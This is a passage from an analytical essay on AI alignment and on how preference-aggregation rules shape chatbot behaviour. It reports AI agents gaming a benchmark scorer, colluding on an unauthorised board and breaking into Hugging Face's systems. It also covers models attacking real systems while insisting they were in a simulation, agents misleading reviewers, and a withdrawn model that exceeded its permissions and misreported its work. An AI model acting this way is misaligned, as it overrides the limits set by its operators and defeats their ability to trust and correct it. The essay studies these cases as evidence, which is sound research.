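It also depends on the technical question. LaCroix argues that even a procedure everyone accepts can't fully solve alignment, because the system may still pursue a poor substitute for the chosen goal, and outsiders may be unable to tell. He also claims that nobody can measure how well a system matches a sufficiently complex goal, since developers could use a reliable measure to build a better system. This seems too strong as an objection to audits. An inspector can make a thousand requests for satire and count the refusals without measuring alignment as a whole. But if the model behaves differently when a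 user puts the request inside a film script, and the inspector doesn't think to try that, the audit could miss violations of the rule the public wrote.

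## Whether developers can now give a system the objective they intend

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can put a chosen goal robustly into a very capable AI. The other three views require developers to have some success at this, but to different degrees. The objection to the power of chatbot companies only requires models that mostly behave as their makers want. Leaving aggregation until later requires systems that keep trying to do what their operators want even when they are far more capable than today's.

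The evidence is easier to sort with three grades of success:

- *Familiar cases*: the system behaves as intended in situations like those its developers trained and tested it on.
- *Unfamiliar cases*: it also behaves as intended in situations they didn't foresee.
- *Uncheckable systems*: it behaves as intended even though it is too capable for people to judge whether it is doing so.

A model succeeds in familiar cases if it writes the mild satire whenever a user asks directly. It succeeds in an unfamiliar case if it still writes the mild version when the request is part of a film script, and nobody thought to train it on film scripts. Anyone can check satire by reading it, so a better example of an uncheckable system is one that designs the safety training for its own successor, where a flaw might escape every human reviewer.

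All three grades describe behaviour, and a model that behaves well may have the intended objective or may only have learned to pass its developers' tests. These two kinds of model behave differently only in cases the tests left out, so developers can learn more about a system's objective from a few unfamiliar cases than from thousands of familiar ones.

### Reducing known faults

The best recent evidence of success comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It examined whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten common faults, including agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy), stating known falsehoods under pressure, complying with disguised harmful requests, and letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes.

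For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They used three to five tests per fault and took the geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. If it closed 80% on one and nothing on the other, it would score zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following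 instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap, while methods from human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The comparison favours the agents, because each human had one attempt and the agents could pick the best of roughly 150. Progress on other faults was sometimes much smaller. In two comparisons on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues report that the agents' usual set-up closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

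In another test, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit covering all ten faults. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%, still well short of 100%. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, so the 2,400 examples don't account for all of its score.

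Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that an earlier system from the same company's fellows programme had reduced a shorter list of faults, including political bias. Together, these results are strong evidence that developers can change a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. They can often reduce a fault quickly and cheaply once they can measure it.

Chen and colleagues say, however, that their agents have nothing to work on when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. They didn't check whether the improvements survive the extensive later training on other tasks that commercial models usually go through. They also note that fixing one fault can make another worse, which is why they had Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults at once.

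### Values that people disagree about

Most people would want a model with fewer of these ten faults, but preference aggregation matters most where people want different things. It would help to know whether developers can also train models to hold contested values.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, claim that developers can already use current technology to train AIs that share the values of, for example, a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist or a devout religious traditionalist. They think developers shouldn't do this. They want every system to meet a fixed standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to local values only within that standard. They treat their claim about current technology as a premise and don't test it.

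Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a system sharing a group's values. If the system only has to answer a questionnaire as the group's members would, the claim is probably right, because nothing about the methods that reduce sycophancy or political bias suggests that they work only on faults everyone dislikes.

But the paper itself contains reasons to doubt any stronger claim. Kazeev and Phan argue that training on people's approval pushes a system to look aligned to its evaluators instead of being aligned. If so, a model trained on traditionalists' ratings may have learned only to give answers that traditionalists approve of. They also cite research which found that models use different internal mechanisms to express values they are prompted to adopt than to express values they already have.

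A proper test would train a separate model on each group's judgments about some topics, then give each model long tasks on topics the raters never discussed. Members of each group would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. For example, the traditionalist model might decline to write satire of a religion, but close a church's soup kitchen to invest in software when it manages the church's budget. It would then follow the group's values in conversation but not when carrying out tasks. Without a test like this, the claim that developers can give a system the objective they intend is plausible for familiar cases but unsupported for the rest.

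### How far do the fixes carry over?

For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept back one test that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

Two details make this less reassuring. Methods tuned on a single test didn't carry over well, so success depended on measuring the same fault in several ways. When the researchers made the agents look for more original methods, the two new methods did at least as well on the tests, but the simulated conversations revealed differences that a developer would have missed from the test scores alone: one was much better on power seeking, and the other was worse on sycophancy.

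These cases are also only mildly unfamiliar, and the researchers already knew which fault to look for. Unfamiliar cases matter most when training has an effect that nobody was looking for.

In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics. Yet the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including answers saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely went away when the training examples showed a user asking for flawed code for a class on security.

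So the model seems to have generalised from the apparent purpose of the examples and not just their content. If so, training can teach a model things the developer did not intend. This tendency might also be somewhat useful, because a small set of well-chosen examples could improve behaviour broadly. But a developer needs to know in advance how the model will generalise.

### The Hugging Face incident

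The most serious public failure so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Most agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

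METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the strings. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the days the agents spent trying to get around it did not raise their scores.

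OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could exploit practice programs. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, which usually leads them to do what the test asks, but in this case it did not. OpenAI found that similar attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication had also increased. The company believes this began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

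OpenAI's intentions did have some effect on the agents. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". The tests also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. In his own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to disguise their cheating from the scorer.

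The agents did have the intended limits, then, but in hundreds of them the drive to pass the test was stronger. It is unclear how typical this is. METR investigated about a week of activity and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable. The tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, but those that did not use the message board may never have found it.

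### Mistakes or bad motives?

A system can make mistakes and still count as aligned under Christiano's definition of intent alignment, so a defender of his view might hope that recent incidents were mistakes by systems that were trying to do what their operators wanted.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit very well with the claim that developers can now give a system the objective they intend. METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

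Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. In four sets of tests, Claude models attacked real systems after a partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they weren't. According to Anthropic's assessment, one model, Opus 4.7, realised that its target was a real company but took it to be part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The attack looks like a mistake, although a careful assistant would have asked first.

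Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Clearer evidence had little effect on its actions until there was no room for doubt, and then it stopped. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. If a system's stated beliefs change to suit the task, it is hard to tell whether it made an honest mistake. Developers need to judge cases like this, but they can't do so clearly if their definition of alignment allows for mistakes but not bad motives.

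Anthropic has made some progress. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That suggests such behaviour is rare, though presumably few of those transcripts gave a model the chance to attack a real system.

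Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later investigated, it found no definite cause, but it did find that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. So a developer can sometimes reduce a fault without knowing its cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents to learn what "motives" lay behind them and how training produced those motives. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

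### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Most of the details come from interviews in the *Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also worse than its predecessor at accurately reporting what it had done.

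Yet the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI wants agents to push through obstacles while staying within the limits that users set, and Jain said it was still difficult to balance the two. Agents that give up too easily are useless, but too much persistence may lead them to treat their own instructions as another obstacle.

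OpenAI knew what it wanted in this case. A month earlier it had said that it was building training exercises to keep models within their original task and permissions. The reports don't give a training date for GPT-6.1 Astra, so those exercises may have come too late for it. They also don't give the frequency with which it broke the rules, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the episode shows that reliability can get worse from one model to the next, even on a fault the developer is trying to fix.

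It also shows that testing can work. The tests found the problem before customers did, and OpenAI gave up a planned release because of it. People could detect the problem because they could compare what the model did with what it had permission to do.

### Systems that people cannot check

Nobody has direct evidence about systems too capable for people to check, partly because no such system exists and partly because nobody could confirm a success if one did. Researchers therefore use substitutes, commonly by having a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding methods for this kind of training.

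That is useful, but the experimenters can measure success only because they have a better source of answers than the weak supervisor. People overseeing a system whose work nobody could check would be in the weak supervisor's position, without that better source.

Many researchers hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could fail even if no AI sabotages the work and people don't get stuck. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so its results might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, which would leave everyone confident in a system that was not aligned.

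The agents in the Anthropic study avoided this problem because their tasks had test scores. Even so, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The rate is low, and the researchers say their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The same behaviour would be much harder to find on a task without a test score.

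The Mythos 5 incident is a small example of how checking can fail. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it. When Anthropic questioned the model, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

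### Why success with present systems doesn't settle the matter

Someone could accept every success reported here and still believe Yudkowsky and Soares, because their claim is only about superintelligence.

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that current techniques could never put a chosen goal into a superintelligence. The reader thinks researchers had a 90% chance of reducing ten known faults in today's models if that is true, and a 95% chance if it is false. Learning that they succeeded should lower the reader's confidence to about 49%. The numbers are invented, but the update will be small whenever the result is almost equally likely under both hypotheses.

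The same reasoning applies to failures, so anyone who dismisses current models' good behaviour as irrelevant to superintelligence can't present their bad behaviour as proof. A reader who thought an incident like the one at Hugging Face was 70% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false should raise their credence only from 50% to 54% after hearing about it.

Evidence from today's models is more relevant to more capable ones if the same causes operate in both. There is some reason to think they do, since developers still reward systems for results they can measure. But a sufficiently capable system might recognise every test, and people might be unable to correct it after a failure. With current models, developers can find a fault, retrain and try again, and nearly all the successes described above depended on this.

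The four views can still be tested against nearer evidence. Their holders haven't all made explicit predictions, but their arguments suggest the following:

| View | What it suggests | What would embarrass it |
|---|---|---|
| No objective can yet be put into a very capable system | Developers fix known faults, but more capable models develop new ones | As models become more capable, they become steadily more reliable in new situations, without developers having to find each fault first |
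| Aggregation can wait | Research keeps systems trying to do what operators want, and the errors that remain are mostly honest mistakes | The same bad motives keep returning in more capable models despite training aimed at them |
| Rules for many people are needed for survival | Companies fix the faults in single systems that cost them money, and the worst trouble arises when many systems interact | The worst harm keeps coming from single systems, despite heavy spending on them |
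| The choice already distributes power | What developers choose makes a large difference to what models do | Models are so unruly that it hardly matters what developers choose |

The results so far are mixed for the first two. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but worse at staying within its limits. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Anthropic's newer models, however, did better than Mythos 5. These few comparisons don't establish a trend, and a defender of either view could reasonably wait for more evidence.

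The Hugging Face agents took on goals from one another, which is some evidence for Critch's view. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also describes a study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. But one company ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could have stopped them at any time, while Critch worries most about systems with different owners, which nobody can stop. Each of Anthropic's incidents also involved only one agent.

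This evidence is the least damaging to the fourth view. A hundredfold difference between two ways of running the same model means developers' choices matter a great deal, even when the results are not entirely what they intended.

### Why partial control makes both questions matter

Developers have partial control over their systems. The objective they aim for affects most of what a model does, so the mootness argument is wrong that choosing it can wait. The technical question also remains open, because a model can still depart from that objective, and the results can be serious.

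Researchers doing the technical work also keep having to ask what a system should aim for. Chen and colleagues' agents could reduce social bias only because people had already written tests that defined it. Someone has to decide whether a model that mocks one faith more gently than another is biased or considerate, and training will make the model conform to whichever answer is in the test.

OpenAI's difficulty with persistence is another example. Suppose a customer asks an agent to get a refund from an airline whose online form is broken. The agent could give up, email the complaints department, email fifty of the airline's staff at work, or break into the airline's computers. Nearly everyone would rule out the break-in, so deciding against it doesn't require a careful aggregation rule. But the customer may be happy for the agent to send fifty emails, and the staff may object. They never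 agreed to deal with the agent, and user ratings won't include their views unless someone decides to ask them. Even if someone does ask and concludes that one email is enough, the developer still has to build an agent that stops after one.

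## How much the aggregation rule changes what systems do

If every reasonable aggregation rule produced much the same chatbot, preference aggregation would be a side issue for today's systems, even if it was important in principle. To measure the rule's effect, researchers have to separate it from developers' other choices about the target.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company trains it on customers' choices between replies, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most customers slightly but hurts poorer students, who need the information to work out how to pay for college.

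The company could change this outcome with any of three levers:

- *Selection*: recruit more students from poorer families as raters.
- *Combination*: count the same raters' answers differently, for example by giving strong preferences more weight.
- *Instructions*: tell the chatbot to mention the grant to anyone who might qualify, whatever the raters prefer.

Only combination depends on the aggregation rule. Selection and instructions are also part of the target question because they help determine whose preferences count. But they could have large effects even if the choice of rule hardly mattered.

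### The voting rule inside ordinary training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method, a scoring model learns from raters' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, the scoring model ranks replies by their Borda count. Here, a reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another candidate, averaged over the candidates. In the satire example, the averages are 62.5% for the mild version, 47.5% for the refusal and 40% for the full satire, so the mild version gets the highest score.

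*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, gives a short proof that the scoring model ranks replies by their Borda counts, which are their actual average win rates. The model predicts how often raters will prefer one reply to another from the gap between the replies' scores. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores also put the replies in order of their actual averages.

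The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen replies, and a scoring model that can give each reply any score. Real scoring models use one set of learned parameters for every reply, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can score reply X below reply Y even when every rater prefers X, which no standard voting rule would do. A developer can therefore choose an aggregation rule and still train a model that doesn't follow it, so combining preferences is partly a technical problem.

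The Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate, and critics say this rewards blandness. Adding near-duplicate replies can also change the winner, and near-duplicates are common because language models tend to word the same answer in many slightly different ways. Suppose someone adds a second, wordier refusal to the satire example, and every rater ranks it just below the first. The first refusal then beats the mild satire by 195 points to 190, although 65 of the 100 raters still prefer the mild satire to either refusal.

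A routine step in data preparation can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems reduce the raters' choices on each pair of replies to a majority verdict before training. In the idealised case, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. The two rules agree on the original three satires, but when the wordier refusal is added, only Copeland still selects the mild version.

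So the rule can change which reply wins. These examples don't show how often that happens, or how much anyone loses when it does.

### How bad the worst case can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether standard training at least makes users well off on average. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could provide by the average utility that the trained model provides. A training method's *distortion* is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

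In the college example, suppose 20% of customers value grant information at 1 and other content at 0, while 80% value other content at 0.1 and grant information at 0. Grant information has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for other content. If customers always choose what they prefer, other content wins 80 to 20, and customers get less than half the average value they could have had. Switching between Borda, plurality and instant runoff wouldn't help, because with two options they all pick the majority's choice. The company needs to know how much each customer cares, but it didn't collect that information.

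Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose less consistently than this. In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing the preferred reply rises with β times the gap in utility. At β = 5, a user with a gap of 1 chooses the preferred reply about 99% of the time, and a user with a gap of 0.1 about 62% of the time. This randomness makes the overall result reflect how much people care, because the choices of those who care little partly cancel out. In the college example, it turns the 80–20 result into almost exactly 50–50. A higher β makes choices more consistent, so they reveal less about how much people care.

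The bounds below are for large β and unlimited comparisons. DPO is a common shortcut that trains the chatbot on raters' choices without a separate scoring model. Nash learning doesn't use scores either. The goal is a model whose replies raters would prefer to any other model's at least half the time.

| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to its earlier version |
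|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most some multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit at all, depending on how developers pick the pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lowest possible for any method, if each user compares one pair | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, so the right-hand column is closer to practice. At β = 5, the exact lower bound is about 2.53, so even the best method leaves some population with no more than about 39% of the best possible average.

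These results show that standard training has no useful worst-case guarantee and that a known alternative has a much stronger guarantee. Real users may lose far less, because a worst-case proof needs only one population for which the method does badly, and that population may be unlike any that exists. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores how well a model generalises from one prompt to another.

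Standards other than average utility can also be reasonable. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first reply fairer. A method with low distortion could still choose the second.

### Losses with real preferences

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used choices that people actually made to estimate losses. The choices were about which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom to save in trolley problems, and which of two chatbot replies is better. The researchers estimated from each person's choices how much that person cares about features such as how long a patient has waited. They then calculated how well off each person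 would be under different aggregation rules, without training any language model.

One comparison is between an optimal rule, which always selects the option with the highest average utility, and a "random dictatorship", which answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. The random dictatorship matters because ordinary RLHF would have the same effect on welfare under idealised conditions, such as raters choosing without error and each having a fixed share of influence over every question.

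| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | New choices correctly predicted from the estimated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

"Welfare" here means the gain over tossing a coin, so for chatbot replies the random dictatorship achieves about three-quarters of the optimal rule's gain.

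Much of this loss seems to come from mixing answers rather than from favoring the wrong one. Suppose 80% of people prefer X to Y, and X is also better on average. The optimal rule always selects X, while the random dictatorship selects Y a fifth of the time. Each choice of Y cancels the gain from one choice of X, so the random dictatorship captures only 60% of the available gain.

A developer can reduce this loss by training the chatbot harder towards the highest-scoring reply. But the people who prefer Y, who used to get it a fifth of the time, would then almost never get it. How hard the developer trains the chatbot could therefore matter as much to them as a change of voting rule, even though it looks like a purely technical setting.

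The same setting may affect whether raters have a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that raters can have a reason to lie when the system looks for the reply with the highest Borda count. No rater gains by lying under Wojtowicz and colleagues' idealised conditions, where the system answers in proportion to the votes.

The four percentages are not equally reliable. The food data come from only 19 people. For the trolley problems, the estimated preferences predicted 60% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be noise, which would exaggerate the loss. The kidney estimates predict choices much better, and they give the smallest loss.

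Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a random dictatorship's worst-case loss has no limit, but the losses they found in their data were 16% to 42%. The worst case requires a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority that weakly prefers the opposite, much like the college example. Their data mostly lack this pattern. For kidneys and food, people largely agreed on which features should count in an option's favour and disagreed about how much they should count. But data about kidney patients can't show how often poorer students' strong preferences conflict with richer customers' mild ones, so chatbot companies would need to look for the pattern in their own data.

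Rules with similar average welfare can also treat particular people very differently. With chatbot replies, the optimal rule, RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some participants worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested another rule that maximises average welfare without letting anyone fall below a set floor. It protected these participants but lowered the average somewhat, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

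### Changing the raters

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested rater selection by training language models. They used PRISM, a public dataset that includes raters' choices and demographic details. They drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained Meta's Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on either the panel's choices or all the raters' choices. They then judged the models against 75 principles written by a separate representative panel of Americans.

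The panel's model did better, and the advantage grew with model size. Sana and colleagues combined the judgments about the models using six aggregation rules, including Borda and Copeland, and all six ranked the panel's model above the one trained on everyone. This is good evidence that selection can move behaviour in the intended direction, though a ranking doesn't measure how far. It is also mild evidence that the choice among these rules often makes little difference. But Sana and colleagues used the rules to compare finished models, so the result doesn't show that training with different rules would produce similar chatbots.

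The panel was an imperfect sample of Americans. Some members lived in other countries and were eligible because their characteristics fitted the quotas. Each quota covered only one characteristic, so a panel could have the right number of women and of people over 65 but hardly any women over 65.

Better selection of raters has a limited effect when groups differ only moderately. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer reply X. Raising the first group's share of the raters from 30% to 50% increases overall support for X from 46% to 50%, which changes the result only when the vote is already close. Selection matters much more when a group with very different preferences is largely missing. If poorer students made up 60% of the raters in the college example instead of 20%, grant information would win under the same voting rule.

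### Asking the public about the rules

Companies have also asked the public what a chatbot's written principles should say. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on a constitution its staff had written.

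The two documents shared roughly half of their ideas, and the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. So a substantially different text had a modest effect on what Anthropic measured. But tests of mathematics don't measure how a chatbot replies to a request for religious satire, so the effect on contested questions may have been larger.

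The public's constitution did not bind Anthropic, but the company later added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The public's constitution also supplied the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues used to judge their models.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported a similar exercise about its Model Spec, its document describing how its models should behave. It asked roughly 1,000 people from several countries to judge replies to contentious prompts and compared their judgments with the Spec. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the text in response to the disagreements. OpenAI chose which changes to make, so this result wasn't binding either.

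The high level of agreement could mean that OpenAI had already written rules most people would accept, in which case a formal vote would have changed little. But high overall agreement can also hide a few questions on which a large minority objects, and the aggregation rule matters most on those questions.

In both exercises, selection and combination could affect the chatbot only through a text that the company controlled, so the public was in effect advising the company on the chatbot's instructions.

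### Which lever is largest?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing selection with combination. The team asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts. People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven models on different versions of these ratings.

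To test selection, they trained models on ratings from different groups and scored them on either toxicity or emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White raters' ratings gave scores 4.7 points better than training on Black raters' ratings, and training on women's ratings gave scores 3.4 points better than training on men's. To test combination, they compared training on every rating with training on the majority's verdict for each reply. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more.

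Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the raters' demographics, but they report the effect of the aggregation rule as a relative change and the differences between groups in percentage points. If majority voting cut toxicity by 6 percentage points, a 53% larger cut would be about 9.2 points, and the difference of 3.2 points would be smaller than any of the differences between groups. If majority voting cut toxicity by 20 points, the difference would be 10.6 points, and the conclusion would hold.

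The comparison has two further problems. The models that kept every rating learned from about three times as many ratings, so the extra data may explain some of their advantage. The study also counts less toxicity as better, whatever the raters wanted. A rule that reduces toxicity more may be safer without being a fairer way to settle the raters' disagreements.

Ali and colleagues also found that the choice of training algorithm had a large effect, which has little to do with either factor. DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO did. A developer who changed the voting rule and the algorithm at the same time could easily credit the wrong one.

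The largest measured effect of instructions is the hundredfold difference that OpenAI found when it ran a model with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software. But the software may account for much of that difference, and the figure is for attacks on infrastructure, which nearly everyone opposes. It therefore doesn't show how much instructions can change what a model does on questions that divide people.

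Instructions probably still have the largest effect on those questions too, because a developer can tell a model to refuse all religious satire. If the model obeys, it will refuse regardless of what the raters preferred or how the developer counted their votes. Changing the panel or the rule can achieve this only if the raters' preferences allow it. The main limit on instructions is technical, since the model may not obey them in every setting.

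Instructions therefore appear to have the largest effect on what systems do, though the evidence is indirect. It is unclear whether selection or combination comes second. Combination doesn't look negligible, given losses of 16% to 42% on real preferences, but those figures come from calculations about an idealised system. An aggregation rule could have a larger effect if a company let it determine what the instructions say, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to that.

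None of these studies varied the panel, the aggregation rule and the written instruction on the same prompts and measured the effects in the same units. Researchers could do this by training small models with two panels and two aggregation rules, running each model with and without a written instruction, and counting how often its usual reply changes. They would need to report the results separately for prompts that divide the raters and prompts that don't. If 95% of every group prefers the same reply, changing the panel or the rule will hardly ever change the winner, and an average over all prompts would hide the cases where it does.

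This would be harder to do for commercial systems, because outsiders would need to know how the developer combined its raters' choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes 18 open problems with aggregation rules that systems learn from data, including how to audit these rules and certify that they have the properties their designers claim.

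## Whether postponing the choice has a cost

Someone can accept that instructions, raters and aggregation rules all affect what a system does and still see no hurry about choosing them. The argument for waiting is roughly:

- P1: Developers can find a training method that works for any objective.
- P2: Once they have it, people will still have what they need to choose an objective well, including data, research and the power to change course.
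- Conclusion: Postponing the choice costs nothing.

If P1 is true, the technical question can be answered separately from the target question. A developer who had solved the technical question could produce mild satire, harsh satire or none, whenever people decided which they wanted. Gabriel disputes P1, but someone who accepts it still has to defend P2.

### Does the training method limit the choice?

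Gabriel thinks the methods developers use may influence which values they can install. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This suits moral theories with the same structure, such as act utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total happiness. He expects other theories to fit less well:

- *Satisficing* views require only that people have enough of certain goods, while a reward maximiser always has a reason to produce more.
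- *Rights* forbid some acts even when the benefits are large. Gabriel thinks it may be hard to guarantee that a system which learns mainly by optimising will respect them.
- *Kantian and contractualist* theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to put its reasons through a hypothetical test. Most systems couldn't do this when Gabriel wrote in 2020.

The last example is outdated, since chatbots can now discuss reasons at length and some developers train them using written principles. The point about rights holds up better. In the Hugging Face attack, agents knowingly went beyond their assigned task, which is the kind of failure Gabriel had in mind, though the attack can't show that reinforcement learning always weakens limits based on rights.

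*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes two limits of the usual reward function, which scores each situation with a single number. It can't express a preference about a pattern over time, such as wanting a satirist to mock different faiths in turn, unless the description of each situation includes a record of the past. It also assumes that people can rank any two options, though someone may be unable to rank a career against a friendship. The paper also lists mathematical tools that handle both cases, so the limits apply to one technique and not to AI in general.

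"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues against aggregated preferences as a target. It argues that developers should instead align each system with standards for its social role that the people with a stake in it have agreed on. If this is right, researchers who spend years perfecting methods for maximising a single aggregate score have already made part of the choice they meant to postpone.

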